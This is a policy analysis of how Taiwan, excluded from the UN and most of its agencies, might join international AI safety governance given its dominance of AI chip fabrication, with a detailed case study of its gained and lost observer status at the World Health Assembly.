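# How diplomatically excluded chip-making states can take part in AI safety governance: the case of Taiwan

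## Taiwan's exclusion from international bodies and its place in AI chip supply

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people, on an island some 160 kilometres off the Chinese coast. Its government's formal name is the Republic of China. The People's Republic of China, usually called China, governs the mainland from Beijing and claims the island as its territory. Few states recognise Taiwan, and it has no seat in the United Nations or in UN agencies such as the World Health Organization. Its factories make most of the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence.

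Taiwan's exclusion from international bodies had little to do with its place in AI chip supply until governments began to discuss rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Under some of the proposed rules, states would count AI chips or monitor the factories that make them. An agreement of that kind would have a large gap if it did not cover Taiwan's factories. Governments usually bring the factories in their territory under such an agreement by signing a treaty, but that option is mostly closed to Taiwan.

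### The vote of 25 October 1971

China was a founding member of the UN in 1945 and has a permanent seat on the Security Council. The Republic of China government first held the seat, and it continued to represent China at the UN for 22 years after it lost the civil war in 1949 and withdrew to Taiwan. States friendly to Beijing repeatedly asked the General Assembly to transfer the seat to Beijing. From 1961 the United States held them off by having the Assembly treat the matter as an "important question", which under Article 18 of the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting.

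In 1971, according to the United Nations record of practice under the Charter, 22 states, including the United States and Japan, proposed the two-thirds rule again, and the Assembly rejected it by 59 votes to 55, with 15 abstentions. The United States then asked for a separate vote on the words that expelled Taipei's delegates. If members had removed those words, Beijing could have taken the seat without the Assembly formally removing anyone. The Assembly rejected the request, 61 to 51. Taipei's delegation announced that it would take no further part, and the Assembly adopted the draft as Resolution 2758 by 76 votes to 35, with 17 abstentions.

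The procedural fight may have mattered less than it seemed to at the time. Abstentions do not count as votes, so a two-thirds majority of the 111 votes cast would have been 74, and the resolution received 76. Some delegations probably joined the winning side once they saw the likely outcome, so nobody can be sure that the resolution would have passed under the stricter rule, but it would at least have come close.

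Thant (1971) sent the Security Council the full text of the General Assembly's resolution the next day, in *Letter dated 26 October 1971 from the Secretary-General*. The resolution has three preamble clauses and one operative sentence. In that sentence, the Assembly restored to the People's Republic "all its rights", recognised its delegates as the only legitimate representatives of China to the UN, and expelled "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", then president in Taipei, from the UN and "all the organizations related to it".

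UN General Assembly Resolution 2758 does not mention Taiwan or the Republic of China by name. The Assembly did not decide who has sovereignty over the island, or whether Taipei might attend a UN body in a lesser capacity, for instance as an observer, a non-member that can attend and usually speak but not vote.

### Two readings of Resolution 2758

Beijing argues that the resolution settled Taiwan's status along with China's seat. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs makes this case most fully in *China’s Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (2025). The paper starts from the one-China principle, which holds that there is one China, that Taiwan is part of it, and that the government in Beijing is its sole legal government. The ministry reasons that in 1949 a new government replaced an old one inside an unchanged country, and so acquired all of that country's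 territory and all of its rights abroad. It also argues that the UN admits only sovereign states, so Taiwan, as part of China, cannot send its own delegates.

The ministry also defends the resolution's omission of the name "Republic of China". It argues that the "Republic of China" had no authority to represent anybody by 1971, so naming it would have conceded the point in dispute. It adds that the Assembly never voted on an American proposal to seat both governments, and it quotes opinions of the UN's legal office, which treats Taiwan as a province of China "with no separate status".

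Britain reads the text more narrowly. Catherine West, a Foreign Office minister, told the House of Commons in November 2024 that the resolution decided only that the People's Republic should represent China at the UN (Hansard, *Taiwan*, 2024). She said it "made no separate or additional determination on the status of Taiwan" and so gives no ground for keeping Taiwan out of the wider international system. The European Parliament (2024) took the same position. Canada's House of Commons followed in November 2024. IPAC, a cross-party alliance of legislators that campaigns for such motions, counts it as the fourth parliament to do so, after those of Australia, the Netherlands and the EU (*Canadian House of Commons Passes Motion on UN Resolution 2758*, 2024). These votes record parliaments' opinions but do not bind UN officials or, mostly, the governments of the countries concerned.

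On wording alone, the British reading looks better, because the resolution settles who represents China without defining China's extent. Beijing's stronger argument is UN practice. When Taiwan applied for UN membership in 2007, the UN's legal office rejected the application on the basis of Resolution 2758 and never passed it to the Security Council, where China would in any case have had a veto. The Secretary-General is also the depositary for many multilateral treaties, so he receives the documents by which governments join them. A 2003 UN handbook for treaty drafters cited the same resolution in explaining that he does not accept such documents from Taiwan. Taiwan therefore could not join an AI treaty deposited with the Secretary-General, even if the British reading were correct. The drafters could name a government as depositary instead, but they would have to plan for this in advance.

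The British government also stops short of proposing Taiwan for full membership of organisations that require statehood. In two written answers that Alton (2024) reproduced in *Taiwan*, it supported membership for Taiwan where statehood is not required and a place as "observer or guest" where it is. It therefore does not dispute that some organisations are for states only. In June 2026, in an answer filed as UK Parliament's *Taiwan* (2026), it again backed Taiwan as an observer at the World Health Assembly. In practice, London and Beijing disagree about forms of participation short of membership.

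### Who recognises Taiwan, and what stands in for embassies

Twelve governments have diplomatic relations with Taipei, according to an October 2026 Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *China sanctions Paraguay and Belize officials over ties with Taiwan* (2026). They are the Vatican and eleven UN members, mostly small states in Central America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. These governments can speak for Taiwan in meetings it cannot attend, but they are too few to win a vote on their own. In September 2026, the UN ambassadors of five of them wrote to the Secretary-General to ask for Taiwan's inclusion, as Focus Taiwan reported in *Allies call for Taiwan's inclusion in joint letter to United Nations* (2026).

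The other governments differ more among themselves than the word "recognition" suggests. Most have a "one-China policy" of their own wording, which need not be Beijing's one-China principle. Britain's dates from a communiqué of 1972 in which, as RUSI's *Time for an Update to the UK’s Taiwan Policy* recounts, it recognised the government in Beijing while "acknowledging" the Chinese position that Taiwan is a province of China. To acknowledge a position is to note that somebody holds it. Herscovitch (2025), in *Five One-Chinas*, sorted all 193 UN members by the language they had used up to 1 January 2025:

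| Position | UN members |
|---|---|
| Recognise Taipei | 11 |
| Recognise Beijing, do not endorse its claim to Taiwan | 40 |
| Accept that Taiwan is part of China, do not endorse the one-China principle | 23 |
| Endorse the one-China principle | 119 |

China's foreign ministry writes that 183 countries have relations with it "on the basis of the one-China principle". That figure counts countries with diplomatic ties to China, whereas Herscovitch counts 119 governments that have endorsed the principle itself. He warns that many official statements are so inconsistent that a country's place in his table is arguable.

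Even the lower number is a majority of the UN, so Taiwan is at a disadvantage in any body where each state has one vote. But the United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which together supply most of what Taiwan's chip industry does not, are all among the 40 states that have never endorsed Beijing's claim. An arrangement among chip-making states would therefore need the consent of governments far friendlier to Taiwan than those whose consent a UN arrangement would need.

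Governments that do not recognise Taiwan deal with it through offices that are not formally embassies. The American arrangement has the most developed legal basis. When the United States switched recognition to Beijing in 1979, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, under which the US government deals with Taiwan through the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT), a non-profit corporation registered in the District of Columbia. Its counterpart is the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO). The two offices sign agreements with each other, so neither government is named as a party. The Act gives these agreements legal effect that a private contract would lack. It provides that American statutes referring to foreign countries or governments also cover Taiwan, and it requires the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of any agreement AIT makes.

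AIT also runs the Global Cooperation and Training Framework, a multilateral workshop programme that began in 2015 and includes Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan. In *Next-Generation Perspectives on Taiwan*, Feinberg, Ferren and colleagues (2026) count nearly 100 workshops, with more than 10,900 participants from over 130 countries. They call the framework Taiwan's most valuable multilateral channel, and note that it exists to share good practice, not to coordinate operations.

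Most other offices have no statutory basis and last only as long as the host wants them. Papua New Guinea decided to close Taiwan's office in July 2026, according to a Chinese government announcement reported in AsiaOne's *China says Papua New Guinea has closed Taiwan's office in the country* (2026). Even an office's name can cause problems for the host. In 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open a "Taiwanese" office in Vilnius, rather than one with the usual "Taipei" in its name. According to Herscovitch, Lithuania and China then recalled their ambassadors, and China put economic pressure on Lithuania and on foreign companies that depended on the Lithuanian market.

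### How an AI chip is made, and where

Engineers at companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design AI chips in software, working out how to arrange tens of billions of transistors. Most of the leading design companies are American. They hand over each finished design as a set of data files, and almost none of them owns a factory.

A fab, a factory that makes semiconductor chips, turns the files into physical chips. Machines project the pattern of one layer onto a polished wafer with ultraviolet light. Other machines etch the pattern in or deposit new material on top, and the cycle repeats for dozens of layers over several months. Only ASML, a Dutch company, can build the type of machine needed for the finest patterns. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates the main AI processors of Nvidia, AMD and Google, mostly in Taiwan.

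An AI processor is of little use unless data reaches it fast enough, so each one needs high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips with vertical wiring through it. South Korea leads in making this memory, with SK Hynix and Samsung. The third large maker, Micron, is American but has big memory fabs in Taiwan.

The next step is packaging, in which workers and machines mount the processor and its memory stacks side by side on a thin base that carries thousands of tiny connections between them. For AI chips, this step requires precision manufacturing, and at times it has been the bottleneck for the whole supply. Most of TSMC's capacity for this kind of packaging is in Taiwan.

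Finally, other firms build the packaged chips into servers, with power supplies, cooling and network links, and fit the servers into racks. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron dominate this business, but many of their plants are in Mexico, the United States or elsewhere, under the law of those countries. Taiwan's hold on fabrication and packaging, by contrast, comes from having the plants on its own territory, so an inspector who wanted to see those steps would have to go there.

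Feinberg and colleagues put Taiwan's share of the world's most advanced chips at the commonly cited "over 90%", but they don't give a year or define "most advanced". The figure usually comes from a 2021 study by Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association, which estimated that in 2019 Taiwan had 92 per cent of the world's capacity for logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) below 10 nanometres, and South Korea had the rest. The nanometre figure is a trade label for a generation of technology, with smaller numbers for newer generations. In 2024 the same two organisations estimated Taiwan's share of capacity in 2022 at 69 per cent, using the same cut-off.

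The 10-nanometre cutoff covered only the newest processes in 2019 but several generations by 2022, so the lower figure does not show that Taiwan lost a quarter of its position in those three years. Taiwan's share of frontier AI processors is probably higher than 69 per cent, since the biggest designers all use TSMC, although TSMC began volume production in Arizona at the end of 2024 and Huawei has its AI chips made in China. The market-research firm TrendForce estimates that TSMC had about 70 per cent of contract chipmaking in mid-2025. That third figure is one company's share of revenue, and it covers chips of every generation, wherever the company's fabs are. It is safe to say that Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but any more exact claim needs a date and a definition, and all of these figures are already old. A large share does not convert directly into bargaining power,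 because the designs and the machines come from abroad.

### Why AI safety governance depends on hardware

AI safety governance is a loose term for several kinds of work. AI safety institutes, which are government bodies with various official names, test AI models and study their risks, such as whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. Developers report serious incidents so that others can avoid repeating the same fault. Technical bodies agree on how to run tests so that a result from one country is meaningful in another. There are also proposals to limit the training of the most powerful models, but none has yet been adopted internationally.

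Taiwan has something to gain and to offer in all of this, but its absence from a testing network or a standards committee does not stop the others from working. Limits on training are different, because of what training consumes. The total number of arithmetic operations in a training run is roughly

chips × operations per second per chip × fraction of that speed achieved × seconds.

An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations to the government. Nvidia's H100 chip, announced in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, a developer would need about 29,000 chips to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Newer chips reduce the number, but it stays in the thousands, and the buildings that house them draw as much power as a town.

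Compute, the processing power used to train and run models, is attractive to regulate because chips, unlike code, data or finished models, can't be copied at almost no cost and without a trace. Each chip comes from one of a handful of fabs and has a serial number, and a government that knows where the large stocks are has a fair idea of who could carry out a large training run. Working out how to track chips in practice is harder, but most schemes are easier if the count begins at the factory, which for AI chips is usually in Taiwan.

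Taiwan is the only producer of advanced chips without a UN seat. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the United States hold other essential parts of the supply chain, but all are UN members and are free to sign international agreements. Kosovo, Somaliland and Northern Cyprus also lack UN seats, but none of them makes advanced chips. Evidence on how to include Taiwan therefore has to come from other fields in which governments needed it to take part in a regime but could not, or would not, treat it as a state.

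### Forms of participation

Governments have found several ways to include Taiwan in international bodies. Taiwan often takes part under another name, most commonly "Chinese Taipei", with rights ranging from a full vote to none.

| Form | What Taiwan gets | Whose consent it needs | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full membership | A vote, documents and the same duties as other members | Existing members, under the body's admission rules | Expulsion or withdrawal |
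| Observer | A seat and usually the right to speak, often for a fixed period | The members or the head of the body, depending on its rules | The invitation does not come again |
| Guest | Attendance at a single meeting | The host or the chair | The meeting closes |
| Parallel commitment | The duties of an agreement, in a separate text with one or more of its parties | The partner government or its unofficial office | Either side withdraws |
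| Unilateral compliance | No rights; Taiwan writes the rules into its own law | Nobody outside Taiwan | Taiwan changes its law |

Taiwan can also found a body of its own. *A table, not a seat* (Huljak, 2026) reports that Taiwan launched the World Alliance for Disaster Management in Taipei in September 2026, and that President Lai Ching-te called it the first intergovernmental organisation Taiwan had established in 55 years. Taiwan does not need to seek admission to a body it founds, but other governments have to be willing to join.

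Arrangements further down the table depend less on the consent of others, and they usually give Taiwan less. To judge a particular arrangement, one has to know its legal form, including who signed what and under which name, and whose consent it needed. Often it does not need the consent of the body's whole membership. Britain, for example, said that attendance at AI safety summits "is a matter for each event's host country".

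What an arrangement delivered also matters. Attending meetings may bring Taiwan nothing, while an exchange of letters may bring inspectors, data or early warning of an epidemic. Exclusion can also harm Taiwan or others in ways that participation would have prevented. This harm is hard to measure because it depends on what would have happened if Taiwan had taken part, and both Taiwan's friends and its opponents have reasons to misjudge it.

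The formal rules are a poor guide to how Taiwan's participation in an international body can end. Taiwan is a full member of the World Trade Organization, and no member has moved to expel it. But when Cameroon hosted the organisation's ministerial conference in March 2026, its government issued travel documents that described the delegation as coming from "Taiwan, Province of China", and Taiwan withdrew. Feinberg and colleagues call this the first time that Taipei had been kept out of a forum in which it holds full membership.

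## World Health Organization: observer status won and lost

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, was the first UN agency to give Taiwan a formal place after Taipei lost China's seat. From 2009 to 2016, a Taiwanese delegation sat as an observer in the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting in Geneva where WHO's members set policy. The head of WHO invited the delegation by letter each spring, without a vote by members or a change to WHO's rules. The delegation stopped attending when she sent no letter.

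In 1972 the World Health Assembly followed UN Resolution 2758 with its own Resolution 25.1, which gave China's place at WHO to Beijing. For the next 25 years Taipei focused on recovering its UN seat and made no separate attempt to return to WHO, according to *The limits of global health diplomacy* (Herington and Lee, 2014), a detailed academic study of the case.

### Bids under changing names, 1997–2007

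Starting in 1997, one of Taiwan's diplomatic allies, usually Paraguay or Gambia, would ask the Assembly to add an item to its agenda on inviting Taiwan as an observer. The request went first to the General Committee, a smaller group of members that settles the agenda. The committee typically rejected it, arguing that Resolution 25.1 had already decided who represents China, so the proposal failed before the Assembly could vote on the invitation.

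Taiwan tried to make the proposal easier to accept by changing the name it used. The first, "Republic of China (Taiwan)", contradicted Beijing's claim to be the only government of China. Between 2002 and 2006 the allies used names such as "Health Authorities of Taiwan" and "Taiwan, health entity", which could describe a body that runs hospitals and tracks disease without being a state, but these proposals also failed. In 2007 the government of Chen Shui-bian, whose Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) rejects the idea that Taiwan is part of China, gave up on softer names and applied for full membership as "Taiwan". Some allies that had backed observer status would not support this, and the application failed. People who had worked on it told Herington and Lee that they had run out of patience after ten years. Softer names evidently did little for Taiwan while Beijing objected to the government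 using them.

Taiwan's supporters made their case on public health grounds. In 1998 an outbreak of enterovirus, which mostly affects young children, killed 78 people in Taiwan. The island had no agency for investigating outbreaks and could not get help directly from WHO. A foundation of Taiwanese doctors lobbied medical associations abroad, and the World Medical Association took up the cause. Beijing also appealed to WHO's role as a health agency, but to oppose Taiwan's proposal. In January 2002 its delegate told WHO's Executive Board that a technical agency "should not be distracted by political issues" and that the proposal was such a distraction, according to a statement on the website of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

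The campaign had one success in these years. In 2005 WHO's members revised the International Health Regulations, the organisation's main legal instrument against the international spread of disease. Under the regulations, each state names an office, called a focal point, that reports outbreaks to WHO and receives its alerts. Taiwan and its allies successfully lobbied for a clause on "universal application", which allowed Taiwan to argue that WHO's own rules required some arrangement for its 23 million people.

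### The 2005 memorandum

On 14 May 2005 the WHO secretariat, the permanent staff under the Director-General, signed a memorandum of understanding with China about Taiwan. Taiwan was not a party to it and had no notice of it. Two days later the Assembly rejected Taiwan's ninth bid for observer status, and China's health minister, Gao Qiang, announced the memorandum. He called it "a big gift to our Taiwan compatriots", according to China Daily's *Beijing okays technical cooperation between WHO and Taiwan* (2005).

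Neither side has published the text. Outsiders know of its contents from a WHO document on implementing it, from Chinese officials' descriptions, and from a summary that Chinese officials gave the Kuomintang (KMT), then Taiwan's main opposition party, which passed it on to newspapers such as the Taipei Times (2005). According to Beijing's account, reported in China Daily (2006), WHO could invite Taiwanese experts to technical activities and send staff to Taiwan, for instance in an epidemic.

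Taiwan's participation came with strict conditions. According to the Taipei Times (2006), the public-health scholar Martin McKee wrote in *The Lancet* that WHO needed the Chinese delegation in Geneva to approve every contact with Taiwan at least five weeks before a meeting, and that the Chinese authorities decided which Taiwanese could attend. Herington and Lee add that Taiwanese officials could attend only in a personal capacity. WHO also agreed not to invite Taiwanese officials of director-general rank or above, which excluded the head of Taiwan's disease-control agency.

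It is less clear why the secretariat signed. Herington and Lee describe the memorandum as an attempt by Beijing to head off a direct link between WHO and a Taiwanese focal point under the new regulations. An American cable from Taipei, which WikiLeaks published, instead describes it as part of a deal, negotiated over many months, to bring Taiwan into the regulations. The deputy director of AIT urged Taiwan not to wreck the deal by publishing the text just because it contained the words "Taiwan, China". Both accounts could be true if the restrictions were a condition of Taiwan's entry. But the regulations took effect in June 2007 and Taiwan still had no contact point at the end of 2008, so if there was a deal, it was slow to take effect.

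The memorandum was an agreement about Taiwan between the WHO and the Chinese government, which objects to Taiwan's presence. Taiwan could not amend it or withdraw from it, and for years could not be sure what it contained. The Taipei Times (2009) reported a May 2009 interview in which Taiwan's president said he still did not know whether the document existed.

### The contact point and the 2009 invitation

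Ma Ying-jeou of the KMT became president in May 2008. His party accepts what it calls the 1992 consensus, under which both sides agree that there is one China but disagree about which government it belongs to. The DPP has never accepted this. Ma offered Beijing a "diplomatic truce", and within a year Taiwan had two things it had sought from WHO for a decade.

The first step was an exchange of letters. According to the Taipei Times (2011), WHO official Bernard Kean designated a "point of contact in Taipei" under the International Health Regulations on 2 January 2009, and the head of Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control (CDC) replied on 22 January. The contact point does much of what a state's focal point does, but setting it up did not require anyone to call Taiwan a state.

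On 28 April 2009 the WHO secretariat faxed an invitation to "the Department of Health, Chinese Taipei" to send observers to that year's Assembly. The secretariat addressed it to a department, under a name that Beijing could accept. The delegates could speak in debates, attend side meetings and lobby members, but they could not vote.

Taiwan's parties disagreed about what this status amounted to. The KMT held that the delegation had nearly the rights of a member state, while the DPP compared its position to that of an international charity. The DPP was closer on the legal form. Herington and Lee list three kinds of observer at the Assembly: non-member states, of which the Holy See is the only one; Palestine, which has its own resolution; and bodies that the Director-General invites from year to year, such as the Red Cross federation and the Order of Malta. Taiwan belonged to the last group.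 But at the Assembly, WHO addressed the minister who led Taiwan's delegation as a minister, and Ma emphasized this.

In May 2011 a DPP legislator released an internal WHO memo from the previous September, which WHO confirmed as authentic. The Taipei Times (2011) reported that the memo instructed staff to use the term "Taiwan, Province of China" and to list information about Taiwan under China. According to the memo, contacts with Taipei on the health regulations were based on an arrangement that China's mission in Geneva had communicated to the Director-General. Ma's officials had been saying they dealt with WHO directly. The opposition called for a boycott of the Assembly, but the health minister went to Geneva and handed WHO's legal counsel a letter of protest.

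Taiwan's nameplate thus read "Chinese Taipei", while WHO's files listed it as a Chinese province. Ma's government knew this was a poor deal but stuck to it to keep its access. Its deputy foreign minister told reporters that the arrangement was unfair but that WHO "had no choice" if it wanted to satisfy China.

### Why the invitations stopped

Observer status has no legal standing under the WHO constitution, so it could end without a decision that anyone could contest. The 2016 invitation came two weeks before the Assembly, after the KMT had lost the presidential election to the DPP's Tsai Ing-wen, according to the Taipei Times (2020). Taiwan's delegation attended a few days after she took office. Taiwan received no invitation in 2017. Beijing had begun to block Taiwan because Tsai would not agree that both sides of the Taiwan Strait were part of "one China", according to *WHO members reject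 proposal to invite Taiwan to participate in annual assembly* (Le Poidevin, Reuters, 2026).

The first Assembly without Taiwan met in May 2017 under Margaret Chan, who had sent all eight of the earlier invitations (Dupont, 2020, *Taiwan – The Contested Bone of Global Health Diplomacy*). Many of Taiwan's supporters blame Taiwan's exclusion on her successor, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who has led WHO since July 2017. In the same article, Gian Luca Burci, formerly WHO's chief lawyer, cautioned against attributing the change to China's support for Tedros's election. He said the invitations had been "almost like a reward" to a friendlier government in Taipei.

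WHO's official explanation is that its Director-General had no mandate to invite Taiwan in 2020. Its principal legal officer, Steven Solomon, said in WHO's *COVID-19 Virtual Press conference* (2020) that Directors-General invite observers only when members clearly support it. He said they invited Taiwan from 2009 to 2016 because "a diplomatically agreeable solution had been found", but by 2020 members had "divergent views". The legal scholar Chen (2020), in *Taiwan and the World Health Assembly*, replied that the Assembly's rules of procedure and past practice plainly give the Director-General discretion to invite Taiwan. Michigan Public (2020) reported that the American secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, took the same view.

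Chen seems right that the Director-General has the legal power to invite Taiwan, since Margaret Chan used it eight times without a vote. Solomon was describing a custom about when to use that power, but the custom sets no threshold for "clear support". Members also disagreed about Taiwan every year from 1997 to 2008, and stopped disagreeing when China dropped its objection. In practice, the custom gives China a veto that appears nowhere in WHO's rules. Burci said as much when he compared inviting Taipei without Beijing's consent to inviting a Swiss canton without asking the Swiss federal government, although the comparison assumes Beijing's position on Taiwan's status.

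### Whether the health argument made a difference

Herington and Lee examined whether Taiwan's seat was a success for "global health diplomacy", the idea that shared health interests can overcome ordinary political disputes. They approached 34 people and interviewed nine, all on the Taiwanese side, including former health and foreign ministry officials, academics and a DPP legislator. Only one serving official in Ma's government agreed to talk, and nobody from China did. Their account of Beijing's motives relies on official statements, WHO meeting records and English-language news reports.

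They conclude that the health campaign kept Taiwan's participation under discussion and gave friendly governments a reason to help, but could not succeed until relations between Taipei and Beijing improved. Beijing relented once Taiwan could take part on terms that did not contradict Beijing's claim to the island.

The sample is biased in two directions. The doctors' foundation that had lobbied for observer status helped to find the interviewees, so they were likely to overrate the lobbying. Several had also served under the DPP, and had reason to say that the KMT won the seat by making concessions. The sequence of events is better evidence than the interviews. Taiwan did not get a seat while the DPP governed, even after SARS, a deadly epidemic, reached the island in 2003. The KMT got one in eleven months. Taiwan then lost the seat in 2017, three years after the study came out. The government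 in Taipei had changed, but the Director-General and the rules had not, and the case for tracking disease in Taiwan was as good as it had been a year earlier.

There is also some evidence from the Chinese side. Chan, Chen and Xu (2010), who spoke to senior health ministry officials in Beijing in 2009, write in *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy* that China dropped its objection that year as relations with Ma's government improved.

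Herington and Lee give two reasons to think that health still played a special role. The first is that WHO admitted Taiwan as an observer while other UN bodies, including the civil aviation agency, kept it out. But the aviation agency had invited Taiwan to its assembly as a guest in 2013, the year before they published and also under Ma. The second is that relations with China were fairly good in the 1990s, yet Taiwan got no seat. But Taiwan made its first bid only in 1997, after China had fired missiles into the waters around the island in 1995 and 1996, so the bids hardly overlapped with the good years. Health may explain why WHO came first and why the arrangement lasted eight years. Otherwise, the record supports their main conclusion more firmly than they state it. If Taiwan's place in an AI safety body depended on a yearly letter of invitation from the body's head, a good safety argument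 probably would not protect that place after an election in Taipei.

### The May 2026 Assembly

Since 2017 the allies have gone back to filing proposals. By prior agreement, two members speak for Taiwan and two against, and the item stays off the agenda without a vote in the full Assembly. Burci called this "a complicated choreography". This arrangement nearly broke down in 2020, when the pandemic forced members to meet by video and they had made no such agreement beforehand. Taiwan then agreed to postpone its bid.

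Eleven of Taiwan's allies submitted the 2026 proposal (Taipei Times, 2026), and the Assembly took it up on its opening day, 18 May. In the debate, reported in Focus Taiwan's *Ally proposal fails, keeping Taiwan out of WHA*, Palau's health minister, Raynold Oilouch, said that Taiwan's exclusion weakens disease surveillance and delays the sharing of information. He also argued that neither Resolution 2758 nor Resolution 25.1 mentions Taiwan or authorises another government to represent it. Paraguay's vice-minister of health added that the world loses what Taiwan could contribute. China's ambassador, Jia Guide, replied that both resolutions confirm the one-China principle and that any participation must follow it. Pakistan supported him. The Assembly's president, the health minister of the Dominican Republic, then left the item off the agenda, and Taiwan was excluded for the tenth year running.

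China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out Beijing's case at more length the same day in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the 79th WHA’s Rejection of the Proposal* (2026). The spokesperson said that Taiwan has no right to attend "unless given approval by the central government", and that the DPP's "separatist stance" has removed the political foundation for approval. If Beijing's approval is enough to let Taiwan attend, then Resolution 2758 does not prohibit a Taiwanese observer, and Beijing is withholding a permission that it gave for eight years.

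It is hard to say how many members agree with Beijing, because the procedure is designed to avoid a count. China's spokesperson claimed the support of an "overwhelming majority" and said that governments had written to the Director-General. In *U.S., EU support Taiwan after no WHA invite for 10th straight year* (Focus Taiwan, 2026), a spokesperson for the EU's diplomatic service said that the one-China principle has "no international consensus". Herscovitch counts 119 governments that endorse the principle, which suggests that Beijing could win a vote, though a government can endorse it and not mind a Taiwanese observer. China may also have organised some of the opposition itself. *中國阻台參與WHA替友邦「寫好論述」？* (胡, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a Taiwanese magazine published what it said were internal Chinese documents about preparing friendly governments' support weeks before the Assembly.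 Nobody has confirmed that the documents are genuine.

### What exclusion has cost

SARS is the best evidence that exclusion from WHO harmed Taiwan. Herington and Lee report that the disease infected 680 people there and killed 81. They write that Taiwan tried to notify WHO directly, that official notifications were slow to get through, and that Taiwan could not get direct technical assistance. According to Chan and colleagues, the major outbreak began on 22 April 2003, and WHO sent three officials on 3 May, with Beijing's consent. The delay was eleven days, or about seven weeks counting from Taiwan's first imported cases in March.

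It is much harder to say how many of the 81 would have lived if WHO had come sooner. American disease specialists were already in Taiwan by then. Most of Herington and Lee's interviewees had good reason to stress the damage, but the interviewees said Taiwan had coped relatively well and that health officials found WHO's expertise useful but not essential.

Taiwan's campaigners more often cite an email that staff at Taiwan's CDC sent to WHO through the contact point on 31 December 2019, after seeing online reports of pneumonia in the Chinese city of Wuhan. In four sentences, the staff mentioned "at least seven atypical pneumonia cases", said that the Chinese authorities believed these were not SARS, noted that the patients were in isolation, and asked for more information. WHO replied briefly that it had forwarded the message to its experts. In March 2020 Taiwan's vice-president said that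 WHO had failed to pass on a warning that the disease could spread between people.

Taiwan CDC's *The facts regarding Taiwan's email to alert WHO to possible danger* (2020) argues that the email's wording conveyed a warning, because "atypical pneumonia" is a common Chinese term for SARS and doctors isolate patients they think are infectious. WHO denied that the email was a warning. At a press conference on 4 May 2020, Solomon read out the whole email and said that WHO had already seen the same reports, according to a transcript that Mendel's *Debunked* reproduces on a web forum. His colleague Michael Ryan added that most atypical pneumonia has nothing to do with SARS. Health experts consulted for TIME's *Taiwan Says It Tried to Warn the World About Coronavirus* disagreed about how to read the email.

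WHO has the stronger case on the narrow question of what the email said. The email does not mention transmission between people, and Taiwan's CDC concedes that it could not have asserted this because it had no cases of its own. The same four sentences from a full member would have given WHO no more information. WHO may well have trusted Chinese statements for too long in January 2020, but Taiwan's lack of a seat did not cause that.

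Taiwan learned something new two weeks later, when two of its clinicians visited Wuhan from 13 to 15 January. After repeated questions, an official admitted that the confirmed cases included two family clusters, one of them a man and his disabled wife. Chuang Yin-ching, one of the two visitors, concluded that the man had infected his wife, since she could not have been to the market where the outbreak seemed to have started. Taiwan told *TIME* that it had shared a summary with "like-minded countries", which it would not name. A WHO member could have raised the finding in front of everybody. But on the day the visitors returned, Wuhan's authorities acknowledged that "limited" transmission was possible, so other countries lost at most detail and perhaps some urgency.

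China denies that any gap exists. Its foreign ministry says that Taiwan has "unimpeded" exchanges with WHO under the health regulations. WHO's *Information sharing on COVID-19* (2020) similarly says that Taiwan's contact point receives communications under the regulations and can log in to the Event Information Site, the protected database where WHO posts news of outbreaks. Taiwan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs accepted the point about the database but complained that WHO had left out other facts. Taiwan's epidemic command centre said in DW's *Could Taiwan help the WHO on coronavirus?* that the data it sent never appeared in WHO's daily updates, so other countries could not see them.

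These statements are compatible. Information reached Taiwan, but much less came out under Taiwan's name, as one would expect if staff followed the 2010 memo and filed Taiwan under China. That practice could cause errors. In February 2020 Taiwan accused China of giving WHO wrong totals for Taiwanese cases, according to Gulf Times' *Taiwan says it didn't need China's nod for WHO meeting*. An agreement to track AI chips would depend on information coming out of Taiwan, since the other members would want data from Taiwan's factories more than Taiwan would want data from theirs.

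Technical meetings, where specialists decide matters such as vaccine strategy, are easier to count. *Taiwan's WHAmmy*, a commentary from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, gives the longest series of counts, which comes from Taiwan's foreign ministry.

| Period | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2008 | Taiwanese attended 21 of roughly 1,000 technical meetings | Herington and Lee |
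| 2009–2019 | Taiwan applied to 187 meetings and got into 57 | Taiwan's foreign ministry, in Takshashila Institution |
| 2011 alone | Of 21 applications, WHO approved 8, rejected 9 and left 4 unanswered | Herington and Lee |
| 2019 alone | Taiwanese experts joined 8 expert meetings and 6 informal ones | WHO's legal officer, in Mendel |
| Year to May 2026 | Beijing approved 18 Taiwanese experts | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |

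The first two rows both come to about five meetings a year, and the figure for 2019, when Taiwan no longer had its seat in the Assembly, is if anything higher. The seat therefore seems to have done little for access to technical work. The World Medical Association (WMA) likewise describes access during the observer years as "very limited". The counts are imperfect because Taiwan chose which meetings to apply for, and China's figure counts people and omits refusals. The sources also don't cover what Taiwan missed by being absent.

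Taiwan's early success against COVID-19 complicates the claim that exclusion endangers the island. USCC's *Beijing's Deadly Game* (2020), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, says that exclusion "imperils the health" of Taiwan's people. It also reports that Taiwan had recorded only 440 confirmed cases and seven deaths by 12 May 2020. Lo Yi-chun, deputy head of Taiwan's CDC, told *TIME* that being shut out had helped, because officials assumed they were missing something and searched social media themselves. Taiwan began screening passengers from Wuhan on the day of the email.

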